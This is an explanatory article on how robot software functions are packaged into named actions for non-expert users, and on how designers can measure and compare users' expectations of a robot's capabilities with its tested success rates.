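# Turning robot functions into actions that non-experts can understand and use

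## How low-level robot functions become actions a person can choose

Low-level functions are operations of a robot's own software or hardware, such as turning a joint, detecting an object or planning a path. People using the robot think in terms of objects such as mugs and cupboards, so interface designers group these functions into actions. An action is a named unit of behaviour, such as "pick up", that runs many low-level functions when somebody selects it.

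Most people who choose a robot's actions are not roboticists. *A Survey on End-User Robot Programming* (Ajaykumar, Steele and Huang, 2021) reviews 45 papers on tools that let non-specialists tell a robot what to do. Some of the tools are for factory and healthcare workers, others are for carers, shop staff, older adults or children, and most are for the general public. Ordinary robot programming is too technical for these users. Even the Robot Operating System, a framework widely used in research laboratories, requires a language such as C++ or Python and an understanding of reference frames, motion planning and kinematics (the geometry of jointed movement). Many people already use robots at home. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of Roomba vacuum cleaners that have worked in private homes above 50 million, and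 several companies are now developing humanoid robots for home use.

### From a request to motor commands

If someone tells a one-armed robot on wheels to "put the mug in the cupboard", its software first needs a list of steps. In *Integrated Task and Motion Planning*, Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues (2020) break a similar request, putting a pot on a stove burner, into four steps: move with an empty hand, pick up the pot, move while holding it, and place it. They call this list a plan skeleton because most of its values are still missing. The software must still choose where the robot stands for each step, how the hand grips the pot, exactly where on the burner the pot will rest, and which path the robot follows in each of the two moves.

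Sometimes no set of values works. If a kettle is on the burner, there is no safe place for the pot, and the planner has to go back and add steps to move the kettle first. Similarly, if the shelf is full, the planner has to add steps to make room for the mug. The steps therefore depend on geometry that the person making the request may never have thought about.

The robot needs perception to fill in the values. *FEIJOA* (Agarwal, Curtis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. To find an object, the software outlines it in the recorded camera images, uses depth readings to turn the outline into points in space, and uses their average as the object's position. It then samples places on the floor where the robot could stand facing the object, discards those where the body would hit something or the arm could not reach, and ranks the rest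 by reach and the travel required. If no place remains, the software refuses the step and returns the reason.

Motion planning comes next. A planner represents each possible posture of the robot as a point in a space with one dimension per joint. It then searches that space for a continuous, collision-free path from the current posture to the desired one.

A robot's lowest-level functions control its motors, or actuators. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the robotics company Figure, describes three layers of control in its humanoid. A slow layer interprets the scene and the instruction, a faster one sets targets for all the joints 200 times a second, and the lowest sends commands to the actuators 1,000 times a second. Figure showed the robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in a four-minute run of 61 actions, so each action took about four seconds and roughly 4,000 rounds of actuator commands.

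FEIJOA has a library of five named skills (navigate, pick, place, push and wipe), and a language model selects among them. In Helix 02, the slow layer takes an instruction such as "carry the bowls to the counter" and passes numerical codes, not named commands, to the layer below. Software of this second kind has no list of named actions to use as a menu, so a designer has to decide what the menu should contain.

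### What an action consists of

Robot planners have a standard way of writing an action down, and it serves equally well for describing one to a user. In the simplest version that Garrett and colleagues give, "pick" looks like this:

- **Parameters:** an object and a location.
- **Preconditions:** the robot is at the location, the object is there too, and the hand is empty.
- **Effects:** the hand holds the object, and the object is no longer at the location.

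A parameter is a setting that somebody supplies. A precondition is what must be true before the action can work, and an effect is what the action makes true. An action defined this way is a template for many commands. With two objects and four locations, "place" covers eight commands, and a third object would raise that to twelve without any new design work.

The fuller version of "pick" also has parameters for the robot's posture, the object's exact pose and the grip. Constraints linking these parameters require the grip to be stable and the arm to be able to reach the object in that posture. Users never see these parameters or constraints. A large part of designing an action is deciding which parameters a person sets and which ones the software fills in.

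Preconditions also determine which actions a robot can offer at a given moment. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes an explanation system for a wheelchair-mounted arm that helps people with severe motor impairments. The system classes an action as available if its preconditions hold and as blocked if they don't, and it records what each blocked action is missing. Pouring into a green mug is blocked until the arm has grasped a container with liquid in it. Cutting an apple is in neither group, because nobody has trained the robot to cut. A user who sees only that nothing happens cannot tell that the pouring problem can be fixed and the cutting problem cannot.

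Besch and colleagues assume that the user has a mental model of the robot, a set of working beliefs about what it senses, knows and can do. They list four ways this model can be wrong. The user may wrongly believe that the robot recognises a kind of object, or that it has detected a particular one, such as the mug on the table. The user may also wrongly believe that the robot can perform an action in general, or that it can perform it right now.

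The commands a robot accepts are a poor guide to what it can do. *Robotic capabilities framework* (2025) defines capabilities as "potential abilities that an agent possesses and can exercise", and adds that conditions affect whether the agent succeeds. It applies this definition to both workers and robots so that people can compare them. A robot's capabilities include whatever its planning and learned behaviour add to its commands. Garrett and colleagues give the example of a robot whose only goal is to get the contents of a blue cup into a white bowl. A green block is in the way of the cup, so the planner has the robot move the block first, even though nobody requested that. An interface may also accept "pick up" for an object that the robot cannot lift.

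### Five levels of detail

Designers of robot software have to decide how much a single action should include. Diprose, MacDonald and colleagues faced this question while programming social robots and then tested different answers with users, as they describe in *Designing an API at an appropriate abstraction level*. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of commands that software offers to programmers. The researchers wanted a robot to speak to a particular person while looking at them. They should have needed to specify only what to say and whom to look at. Instead, their tools required them to command the speech synthesiser, search the face detector's output for the person's head, and turn the robot's head by controlling its joints.

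They sorted what a social robot does into five levels of abstraction, with higher levels hiding more of the robot's detail. Their subject was social interaction, and the right-hand column below extends their scheme to the mug.

| Level | Examples from Diprose and colleagues | Counterpart for the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for controlling primitives | state machines, rule-based systems | "after dinner, put away every mug" |
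| Emergent primitives | dialogue, turn-taking, displaying emotion | "put away" |
| Social primitives | speaking, gesturing, perceiving speech | "pick up", "place" |
| Algorithm primitives | speech synthesis, face tracking, inverse kinematics | object detection, path planning |
| Hardware primitives | servo control, laser scanner | joint motors, gripper, depth camera |

Looking at someone's face is a social primitive. It combines two algorithm primitives, face tracking and inverse kinematics (working out the joint angles that point the head the right way), with a hardware primitive, servo control. Emergent primitives combine social primitives. For example, gaze, gesture and facial expression can together display an emotion. Emergent primitives are harder to reuse because they start to contain material specific to one setting. Methods for controlling primitives put primitives of any kind in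 order and attach conditions to them.

Diprose and colleagues use "primitive" at every level, but the word is more helpful to a user if it means the smallest unit that a given interface lets them command. Choregraphe, a visual programming tool for the small humanoid Nao, has blocks for controlling the robot's lights as well as blocks for speaking and standing up, so turning on a light is a primitive there. Interaction Blocks, another visual tool, offers nothing smaller than a piece of conversation, such as a question with its answer, so its users cannot control the lights.

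An action can also contain other actions. Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt, in *Guidelines for a Human-Robot Interaction Specification Language*, describe a hotel robot with an action called "complete delivery". The robot opens its tray, closes it once the guest has the item, asks for a rating from one to five, does a "happy dance" if the rating is four or more, and says goodbye. The dance itself contains commands to turn left and right, one every half second. Porfirio and colleagues note that tools for non-engineers usually supply general primitives such as move, carry, lift and hold, and hide the engineers' code for sensing and motor control.

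### Norman's two gulfs

Hiding the code solves only part of the user's problem. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) separates two difficulties that people have with any machine. The gulf of execution is the gap between what a person wants and the form in which the system accepts commands. This gap is wide for a person who wants the mug put away but finds a row of sliders for joint angles. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between what the system displays and what the person needs to judge whether the goal has been reached.

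Their example of the second gulf is a water tank. A user wants to control how fast the water rises, but the meter shows only the current level, so the user has to keep watching it and work out the rate mentally. Displaying the rate would remove that work.

Named actions mostly narrow the gulf of execution, the gap between what a person wants to do and the commands a system offers. Hutchins and colleagues observe that commands close to the user's own terms make tasks easier to specify but are less general, because a task that does not break down into the available commands becomes difficult or impossible to express. They also warn against mistaking the ease that comes with practice for good design. Someone who has used an awkward system for long enough stops noticing the effort, but a new user still faces the same gap. Robot engineers who test their own interfaces can easily miss this problem.

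Named actions can leave the gulf of evaluation as wide as before, or widen it. When the hotel robot's battery falls below 10% on the way to a room, its program cancels the delivery and sends it to charge. The guest sees only that the order has not come. A message that an action has finished is also weak evidence for software that the action succeeded. Agarwal and colleagues took 20 placing and wiping steps that had failed on the real robot and replayed them to the language model that directs it. Given only a status message, the model marked the failed step as done in 9 cases. Adding pictures from before and after the step reduced this to 6, and adding the assessment of a separate model that only checked the result reduced it to 2.

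### What can it do, and what is it about to do?

Roboticists usually use "legibility" to describe movement. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, define legible motion as motion that lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently. They contrast it with predictable motion, which matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. For example, a robot hand might reach for a green object that stands close to a red one. A straight reach is predictable, but for much of the way an observer can't tell which object the robot is reaching for. A path that first swings away from the red object is less predictable, but it lets the observer infer the goal sooner.

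The inferences run in opposite directions, and Bayes' rule connects them:

$$P(G \mid \xi) \propto P(\xi \mid G)\,P(G)$$

Here $G$ is a possible goal and $\xi$ is the part of the movement seen so far. A legible movement early on makes the left-hand side large for the true goal. A predictable movement is likely given the goal. In the model Dragan and Srinivasa use, a path's likelihood falls exponentially as the path becomes less efficient.

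What counts as the goal depends on the situation. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026), 45 people walked past a wheeled robot in a hallway. They moved more smoothly and rated the robot as more competent when its path signalled which side it would pass them on than when it signalled its destination. This was clearest when the robot kept updating the side as they approached. In a second study, also with 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted walkers move smoothly, but their ratings of the robot did not consistently reflect this benefit.

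None of this shows people what the robot can do. When a robot's hand moves clearly towards a cast-iron casserole, people can tell what it is reaching for, but not whether the arm can lift it. Pagliarani and colleagues distinguish "behavioral intelligibility" (whether people can anticipate the robot's actions and infer its goals) from "perceptual alignment" (whether they correctly judge its abilities, reliability and limits). The choice of actions, names and parameters mostly affects perceptual alignment, or the legibility of capabilities, because each action on a menu implies that the robot can do it.

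### An example robot

Such claims are easy to check with an invented example, a home robot on wheels with one arm. The robot can lift 1 kg, and its gripper opens 8 cm. In invented tests, it picked up mugs in 45 of 50 tries and drinking glasses in 30 of 50, which gives success rates of 90% and 60%.

The width and weight limits belong among the preconditions of "pick up". A 2 kg casserole exceeds the weight limit, so software that has its weight on record can refuse the action before the arm moves. A drinking glass may satisfy every precondition, and the robot may still fail to pick it up in two tries out of five. The planner's template has no field for this failure rate. Garrett and colleagues limit their survey mainly to problems in which actions are deterministic, so "pick" always ends with the object in the hand. Only tests can show how often a real gripper achieves this.

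Public demonstrations often leave out how often the robot fails. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* pointed out that Figure gave no error rates for the dishwasher run and did not disclose how many attempts the footage took. Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, report that Spot completed 35 of 50 tasks. Physical skills caused 13 of the 15 failures, and the other 2 came from selecting the wrong object or from faulty reasoning. Physical skill also limits the invented robot. With one try at the grasp, it can be expected to get a glass into the cupboard at most six times in ten, however well the rest of its software works.

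## Finding out what users believe the robot can do

Tests measure how often the invented home robot picks up a mug (90% of tries) or a drinking glass (60%), but not what its owner expects. An expectation gap is the difference between what a user believes the robot can do and what it does when tested, so a designer needs figures for both to measure it. Beliefs are harder to measure because people form many of them before they have used the robot and don't always act on the ones they report.

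### Where beliefs come from before first use

According to Schramm, Dufault and Young (2020), in *Warning*, people who have never used a robot judge it by its appearance, its actions and loosely related experience such as films. In their example, a person sees a humanoid robot and expects it to hold a conversation, although its shape is no evidence that it can.

The University of Skövde's *What do you expect from a social robot?* (2024) describes Julia Rosén's doctoral research on people's expectations of social robots. It gives Star Wars, Terminator and Star Trek as examples of stories in which human-like robots think and feel as people do. *Great Expectations?* (Horstmann and Krämer, 2019) examined how people's experience of robots, in the media and in real life, relates to their expectations. Pagliarani and colleagues cite it as evidence that exposure to fictional robots measurably raises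 expectations of real ones.

Advertising also shapes what users believe a robot can do. Pagliarani and colleagues observe that makers of home robots lead with expressive faces, plush surfaces and selected demonstration videos, which build trust before a buyer has seen the robot do anything.

People make fairly specific guesses about a robot from its body. Malle, Fischer and colleagues report in *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots* that people infer from a torso, arms and fingers that a robot can perceive, learn, act and communicate, and from eyelashes, skin and clothing that it has feelings and a sense of right and wrong. The home robot's arm therefore prompts beliefs about perceiving and acting, the abilities a kitchen task needs. Leaving off a cartoon face would probably not change those beliefs much.

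Researchers add to the problem. In a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, a hidden person operates a robot that appears to act by itself. Malle and colleagues note that experimenters do not always explain this thoroughly afterwards, so some participants leave overestimating what robots can do.

### Guessing one skill from another

Much of the trouble comes from a habit that Malle and colleagues call "expanded inferences." A person sees a robot do one thing and assumes it has the other skills that would go with that one in a human.

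Users sometimes assume that a robot has a skill because a person would need it to do what the robot does. When a robot greets a visitor with "Hi, how are you?", the visitor assumes that it can answer the same question, or at least that it understands speech, but it may do neither. In other cases, users assume a skill because it usually accompanies the visible one in people. Malle and colleagues describe a robot that can entertain or even tutor a child but cannot recognise that the child is choking on a toy. No parent would expect that combination in a human tutor. Similarly, when a robot looks where a speaker is looking, people take it as a sign that the robot has understood, though a simple algorithm can produce the movement without any understanding.

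The inference works for people, since someone who can carry a tray of wine glasses across a crowded room can also pick up a mug. It fails for robots because engineers can give a robot one skill without the others that would support or accompany it in a person. Suppose the home robot puts a mug in the cupboard while its owner watches. The owner may then believe that the robot can tell a clean mug from a dirty one, would notice if the mug were still half full, and can put away a glass just as well. The demonstration supports none of these beliefs, and the tests contradict the last one.

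The greeting example is dated, because a robot with a language model can easily answer "how are you?" But better conversation gives people more from which to infer other abilities. A robot that fluently explains how to handle crystal may not be able to hold it in its gripper. Malle and colleagues also doubt that a manual can prevent these inferences, since people have made them about one another countless times.

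### Evidence on appearance and experience

Asking people whether a robot has a mind is a poor way to find out how they think about it, because many will answer no and then treat it as though it had one. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, therefore used an indirect method. They showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots, with 60 people per robot. In a database that rates robots' human-likeness out of 100, Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has an arm with a gripper, scores 9.85, the small humanoid Nao scores 45.92, and Nadine, built to look like a real woman, scores 96.95.

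All the participants read that their robot did household chores by itself. Each then saw ten actions drawn at random from a list of 26 and wrote the explanation they would expect the robot to give for each. Kopecka and Such sorted the 1,800 answers by whether they implied a mental capacity. "It saw creases in the fabric" implies perception, and "the robot wants to look after the user's health" implies desire. "It's been programmed to separate lights and darks" implies neither. A second researcher independently sorted half of the answers, with good agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

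Most explanations implied that the robot had mental capacities, whichever robot people had seen, and the share was higher for more human-like robots. People mostly implied that the robot perceived, wanted or thought. They rarely mentioned feelings or a choice between alternatives.

The rise in mental explanations as robots look more human is easier to accept than the high overall share of such explanations. Kopecka and Such counted "to keep the plant healthy" as a desire, but people also talk that way about thermostats. The prompt, "Why did the robot do it?", also invites reasons. And with only one robot at each level of human-likeness, the effect of human-likeness can't be separated from that of the other differences between Nao and Nadine. Still, even the plainest robot, the one closest to the invented home robot, drew mostly mental explanations, so a designer cannot count on a mechanical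 look to keep expectations modest. The individual answers are also useful. Someone who writes that the robot saw creases in the fabric has stated a belief about its camera that an engineer can test.

Previous experience also had a strong effect on expectations in Rosén's doctoral thesis *What did you expect?* (2024). People who had dealt with robots directly had different expectations than people who knew them only at second hand. People also regarded social robots as human-like and as machines at the same time. Rosén warns researchers that expectations can be a confounding variable. If one group of testers includes more people who have used a robot before, an apparent difference between two interfaces may be a difference between the people who tried them. Any study of the home robot should therefore record which robots each participant has used before, including robot vacuum cleaners.

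A group at the University of Manitoba has built a framework for designers around these sources of expectations. Schramm and colleagues produced the initial version, and *Clarifying Social Robot Expectation Discrepancy* (Berzuk and Young, 2023) then proposed comparing cases by where the expectation came from. *Expecting the Expected* (Berzuk, Simon and Young, 2025) combined a model of how people form expectations of robots with a taxonomy of those expectations, drawing on psychological and sociological theories of what people expect from each other and on a review of expectations in human-robot interaction. Knowing where an expectation came from helps designers choose a remedy. Two owners may both expect the robot to handle glasses well, one because of a promotional video and the other because an earlier robot did. The maker can re-edit the video, but the second owner's belief comes from experience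 with a different robot and needs another remedy.

### Asking before the design is fixed

Users leave many of their expectations unstated when they give instructions. For example, "Put the mug away" usually means to empty the mug and put it the right way up in its usual cupboard. *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)* (2024) recommends robot task analysis for finding these unspoken requirements. This method adapts applied cognitive task analysis, a set of interview techniques that bring out the judgements behind skilled work.

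The main tool is a matrix. One axis lists parts of the robot's design, such as the sensors, task planner, motion planner and human interface, and the other lists what people expect. Designers use each cell to check whether that part has to change to meet that expectation. For example, people expect an agent to look at the item it is about to handle. That affects the interface, because the robot needs something people recognize as a gaze, and it may affect the motion planner, because the head or camera has to turn at the right moment.

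Some cells will contain a conflict that the design can't remove. For example, a robot looking for a lost object may use Bayesian search, which guides it by the probability of finding the object in each place. Its route can look wasteful to someone who expects the shortest path. According to the paper, educating the user is more appropriate here than changing the search. Marking such cells early gives the designer a list of what to explain in the interface.

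Interviews show which beliefs matter. Measuring them takes questions about particular objects and actions. The four kinds of mistaken belief that Besch and colleagues list make a good checklist. For the home robot the questions might be:

- Can it tell a drinking glass from a vase?
- Has it noticed the glass behind the kettle?
- Can it pick up a glass like this one?
- Could it do so at this moment, with a mug already in its hand?

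General ratings are much less useful for this purpose. *Using Design Metaphors to Understand User Expectations of Socially Interactive Robot Embodiments* (Dennler et al., 2022) measured expected competence with the words "capable", "responsive", "interactive" and "competent". Such ratings can show that people expect more of one robot than of another, but a "capable" score can't be compared directly with a success rate. The paper's perception items, such as "is able to perceive what I perceive", are closer to testable. That item is still too broad for a kitchen, where a person who agrees with it may be right about mugs but wrong about clear glasses, which depth cameras often misread.

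A simple alternative is to have people tick the things they think the robot can do. Ricci, in *Expectation vs. Reality*, draws the user's assumptions and the robot's actual capabilities as two overlapping circles and calculates two percentages from them. Suppose a user ticks ten abilities, and tests show that the robot has six of them, plus six others that the user did not tick. Then 60% of the user's beliefs are true, and the user knows about 50% of what the robot can do. Both percentages are useful because a low first one means that the user assumes too much, while a low second one means that the user is unaware of some abilities. An ability that works only some of the time, such as picking up a glass three times in five, is hard to count because it fits neither inside the circle of actual capabilities nor outside it.

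That is why the most useful question asks for a number: "If the robot tried to pick up this glass 50 times, how many times would it succeed?" The participant should see the actual glass, or a photograph of it, and the question should match the test exactly. Retries are an easy thing to get wrong. The home robot succeeds with a glass on 60% of single tries. If it may try twice, and the tries are independent, it succeeds in

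$$1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$$

or 84% of cases. A user who answers 80% while imagining a second try is nearly right. The same answer about a single try is 20 points too high.

A small trial run can show which questions people misunderstand. Kopecka and Such first asked five people how the robot should explain an action. For a robot that had suggested a popular café, one of them wrote "Try this cafe", which the robot might say but which doesn't explain the suggestion. The researchers changed the question before running the study.

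### The signed gap

With both figures in hand, the calculation is a subtraction. For each task $i$,

$$g_i = e_i - s_i$$

where $e_i$ is the success rate the user expects and $s_i$ is the rate measured in tests. A positive gap is overestimation and a negative one is underestimation. Suppose users expect the home robot to succeed 80% of the time with mugs and with glasses.

| Object | Expected | Measured | Signed gap |
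|---|---|---|---|
| Mugs | 80% | 90% | −10 points |
| Glasses | 80% | 60% | +20 points |
| Average | 80% | 75% | +5 points |

The users are wrong about both objects, but in opposite directions, so the average gap of +5 makes them look only slightly optimistic. They may wash and put away mugs that the robot would have handled well, and they will hand it glasses that it drops. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend reporting overestimation and underestimation separately because the two have different consequences and remedies.

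The average can be made to look better still. If a household has two mugs to put away for every glass, weighting the gaps by use gives

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(-10) + \tfrac{1}{3}(+20) = 0$$

and the users appear to have no expectation gap at all. Averaging over people can do the same damage. If half the users expect the robot to succeed with every glass and the other half expect 20%, their mean is 60%, exactly the measured rate, and not one of them is right. A designer should look at the gap for each task and at the spread of answers before quoting any average.

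The robot's measured success rate is also uncertain. With 45 successes in 50 tries, a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate with mugs runs from about 79% to 96%. The users' estimate of 80% falls just inside that interval, so their apparent underestimation could be due to chance, and the ten-point gap is weak grounds for redesigning an interface. If the success rate stayed at 90% over 200 tries, the interval would narrow to about 85% to 93%, which would exclude 80%. For glasses, the interval runs from about 46% to 72%, well below 80%, so the users' overestimation is unlikely to be due to chance.

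### Calibration, resolution and specificity

In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) use three terms to describe how well trust fits a machine. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part or function of the machine.

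People can be good at one of these and bad at another. Here are three invented users of the home robot, whose real success rates are 90% for mugs and 60% for glasses:

| User | Expects for mugs | Expects for glasses | Gaps | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 80% | −10, +20 | +5 |
| Ben | 100% | 70% | +10, +10 | +10 |
| Chloe | 60% | 90% | −30, +30 | 0 |

Ana's answers show no resolution, because she expects the same performance with mugs and glasses when the actual difference is 30 points. Ben is too optimistic, and his average gap is twice Ana's, but he has the difference between mugs and glasses exactly right. Telling him that the robot fails a little more often than he thinks would correct both of his beliefs. The same message would improve Ana's estimate for glasses but worsen her estimate for mugs. Chloe wrongly expects the robot to do better with glasses than with mugs,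 perhaps because glasses weigh less, but her average gap is zero because her two errors cancel out.

Trust lacks specificity when it spreads from one function to another. Pagliarani and colleagues describe a user who sees a robot grasp reliably and assumes that it will also hand objects over safely. This is the inference that Malle and colleagues describe, applied to reliability. To detect it, a designer has to ask about functions the user has not yet seen, such as handing over a mug after a session in which the robot only put mugs away. Lee and See also distinguish temporal specificity, the degree to which trust follows changes in the machine from one moment to the next. If the robot's cameras need light, an owner who is just as confident in it with the kitchen lights off shows little temporal specificity.

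Pagliarani and colleagues place the burden for all this on the robot, since users can only distinguish levels of performance they can observe. If Ana has watched the robot put away a dozen mugs but has never seen it try a glass, her estimate of 80% for both is a reasonable guess from poor evidence.

### Comparing what people say with what they do

The success rate a user expects is a belief. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that grows out of beliefs, and reliance as behaviour, with an intention in between. Other factors affect each step, including workload and confidence in one's own skill. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. An owner who puts the glasses away by hand may distrust the robot, or may just be quicker at it.

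Even a perfectly rational owner would not act on the expected success rate alone. Suppose that putting a glass away by hand costs an amount of effort $c$, that a failed attempt by the robot costs $L$, and that a successful one costs nothing. The owner should hand over the glass only if the expected success rate is above

$$p^* = 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose Ana thinks the robot has an 80% chance of putting a glass away without breaking it. If breaking a tumbler would be four times as bad for her as the effort of doing the job herself, delegating is worthwhile when the robot's chance of success is above 75%, so she gives it the tumbler. If the glass is an heirloom and breaking it would be ten times as bad as the effort, the threshold rises to 90% and she puts it away herself. Her belief about the robot is the same in both cases, but a researcher who records only what she delegates might conclude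 that she trusts it more in the first.

People can also rely on a robot more than their ratings of it suggest. Pagliarani and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants carried out irreversible and privacy-sensitive requests from a visibly faulty home robot, even though they rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy. Malle and colleagues suggest that behaviour can differ from belief in this way partly because people follow social norms with robots. Someone may answer a robot's greeting to be polite or to play along, without thinking that it understands.

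So a study needs both questions and observation, preferably in the same session. One way to connect them is to ask users to predict an outcome just before the robot acts. If the researcher asks only whether the robot will succeed, Ana will say yes every time, since she expects it to succeed 80% of the time with every object. Over the 50 mugs and 50 glasses in the tests, she would be right 75 times. A user who knew the true rates of 90% and 60% would also say yes every time and get the same score. The researcher can tell the two users apart by asking how likely success is, from 0 to 100%.

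After the prediction, the researcher can let the user decide what to do and record what they hand over to the robot and what they keep back, how closely they watch, whether they step in before anything has gone wrong, and which actions they never try. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend collecting similar measures alongside users' estimates, including how often people intervene or override the robot, avoid it unnecessarily, or pull away to protect themselves.

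When users' questionnaire answers don't match their behaviour, the designer needs both to choose a remedy. If Ana expects the robot to handle glasses successfully 80% of the time but never lets it near one, the designer should ask her how bad a breakage would be before trying to raise her confidence. If another user expects 30% but leaves the room while the robot works, they may have given the researcher a cautious answer, or their glasses may be plastic.

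### Measuring again after people have used the robot

Much research on trust in robots relies on one questionnaire after a short encounter. Rosén criticises this in the Skövde article because expectations can change before, during and after an interaction. Pagliarani and colleagues add that appearance and novelty dominate first impressions and that the novelty fades over weeks. They cite a caregiving study in which a single brief interaction with a soft gripper significantly increased people's trust in robots. One short interaction is evidently enough to change people's opinions, but it gives them little chance to learn when the gripper fails.

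Rosén, Lindblom and Billing designed their social robot expectation gap evaluation framework, published in 2022, to track changes in users' expectations. According to Rosén's thesis, it supports the systematic study of expectations over time and takes account of the setting in which people meet the robot. The designer identifies users' expectations, then brings them into line with the robot through its design and the way its makers present it. Evaluation therefore covers the promotional video and the salesperson's talk as well as the robot itself. In 2023 the three published a paper on applying the framework, and in 2024, with Maurice Lamb, they published an in-person investigation of previous experience.

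A similar evaluation of the home robot could start before the owner has seen it. The owner says what they have used before and estimates how likely the robot is to succeed with mugs, with glasses and at a few actions it lacks, such as cutting an apple. They answer again after seeing the robot and its menu but before it moves. Any change at this stage comes from the robot's body, the words on the menu or the presentation, because the owner has no other new evidence. During use, the researcher records what the owner predicts, what they delegate and how they supervise the robot. The owner repeats the estimates after the first session and again some weeks later, in their own kitchen if possible. Pagliarani and colleagues ask researchers to publish who the users were, what experience they had and how the questions were asked, since each can change the result.

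The robot needs retesting on the same schedule, because its capabilities may change as it learns or wears out. Ricci treats them as static apart from temporary effects such as battery level, which is doubtful for such a robot. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a learned behaviour may improve while the user's beliefs stay as they were after the introductory session, and that hardware may wear while uneventful use makes the user more confident. Suppose an update raises the home robot's success with glasses from 60% to 85%. Ana, who still expects 80%, now underestimates it by 5 points instead of overestimating it by 20. Mugs were the one task she had good reason to trust it with, but if gripper wear meanwhile cuts its success with them to 75% and months of good service raise her expectation to 95%, she now overestimates it by 20 points.

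## Describing what the robot can do in the user's own words

Before a researcher asks an owner how often the robot will pick up a glass, somebody has to establish that "pick up" is something the robot does and that the owner knows when the term applies. The engineers' list of commands is not enough, since a robot's commands differ from its capabilities.

### Keystrokes and defeating the monster

*Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) illustrates the difference with a small game based on *The Legend of Zelda*. The hero, Link, has to defeat a monster called Ganon, fetch a key and escape through a door. The software that plays the game has five keystrokes. W, A, S and D turn or move Link, and E does everything else. W turns Link to face up if he faces another way, and moves him up one cell if he already faces up and the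 cell is free.

Someone could learn all five keystrokes and still not know whether the software can defeat Ganon, because that depends on how well it plans. The keystrokes also correspond poorly to what a player would want to do. E picks up the key when Link is beside it, but defeats Ganon when Link is beside him and facing him. No single keystroke takes Link to the key, and the sequence that does depends on his starting cell.

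Verma and colleagues add that capabilities can change while the commands stay the same. If a developer replaces the planning software, the game still has five keystrokes, but the new software may win games that the old software lost. Likewise, the home robot's arm accepts the same joint commands before and after an update that lets it handle glasses.

In this game, the method found six capabilities: going next to Ganon, to the key or to the door, defeating Ganon, picking up the key, and opening the door. A similar method could help designers create a menu for a robot such as Helix 02, whose software contains no named actions.

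### From detailed states to the user's words

The method has to connect two descriptions of the same situation. The robot's software works with a detailed state, which includes every joint angle and every object's coordinates. The user has a small vocabulary of facts, such as "the mug is on the table" and "the hand is empty". Verma and colleagues write $S$ for the set of detailed states and $\tilde{S}$ for the set of descriptions in the user's vocabulary, and connect them with a function

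$$f: S \to \tilde{S}$$

that gives each detailed state one description. Many detailed states share a description. The set of all those that a description $\tilde{s}$ covers is $f^{-1}(\tilde{s})$. With only the two facts above, a mug in the middle of the table and a mug at its edge look the same, whichever way their handles point.

Each fact in the vocabulary needs a yes-or-no test that software can run on a detailed state. In a toy-block example from Verma and colleagues, block *a* is on block *b* if *a* is higher and the two have the same horizontal coordinates. By that test, the top block in a stack of three is also "on" the bottom one, and a block that a gripper is holding in the air above another is "on" that block. Verma and colleagues accept that a vocabulary can be inexact in this way.

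They also take the vocabulary as given. Srivastava and Verma (2025), in *User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, suggest ways to get one. People who work in the same place, such as a factory, often already share terms. Otherwise the designer can teach users a fixed set of terms or use software that extracts people's concepts from examples.

A capability then has three parts:

$$\tilde{c} = \langle \text{args}(\tilde{c}),\ \text{pre}(\tilde{c}),\ \text{eff}(\tilde{c}) \rangle$$

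The arguments are parameters, or slots for objects, and the other two parts work as they do in a planner's template. A precondition can require a fact to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out. An effect can make a fact true, make it false, or leave it as it was. "Defeat Ganon" looks like this:

- **Arguments:** a player, a monster and two cells.
- **Preconditions:** the player is in cell 1, the monster is in cell 2 and next to the player, and the monster is alive.
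- **Effects:** the monster is no longer alive, no longer in cell 2 and no longer next to the player, and cell 2 is empty.

An engineer fills in the planner's template for a command that the robot already has, but a capability describes a result that the robot can reach by whatever sequence of low-level functions its software finds. The description of "defeat Ganon" therefore does not mention the E key or the direction Link is facing.

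### How the algorithm learns a description

The algorithm begins by collecting examples of behaviour. It gives the software random tasks in a simulator, each with a starting state and a goal, and records every state along the way. If it did this with the home robot, one recording might contain these moments:

| Recorded moment | In the user's vocabulary |
|---|---|
| Arm folded, mug standing on the table | mug on table, hand empty |
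| Arm halfway to the mug | mug on table, hand empty |
| Open fingers on either side of the mug | mug on table, hand empty |
| Fingers closed, mug 5 cm above the table | holding mug |
| Arm folded again, mug in the fingers | holding mug |

After translating the recording, the algorithm deletes the repeats, which reduces five moments to two with a single change between them. Each such change is a candidate capability, and its effects are the differences between the two moments. Here, the robot is now holding the mug, the mug is no longer on the table, and the hand is no longer empty. The recording also rules out some preconditions. The robot succeeded with an empty hand, so the capability can't require a full one.

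Next, the algorithm generalises over objects by replacing names such as "blue mug" and "kitchen table" with numbered slots, then merging candidates whose preconditions and effects now match. Recordings of a blue mug and a white mug therefore produce one capability.

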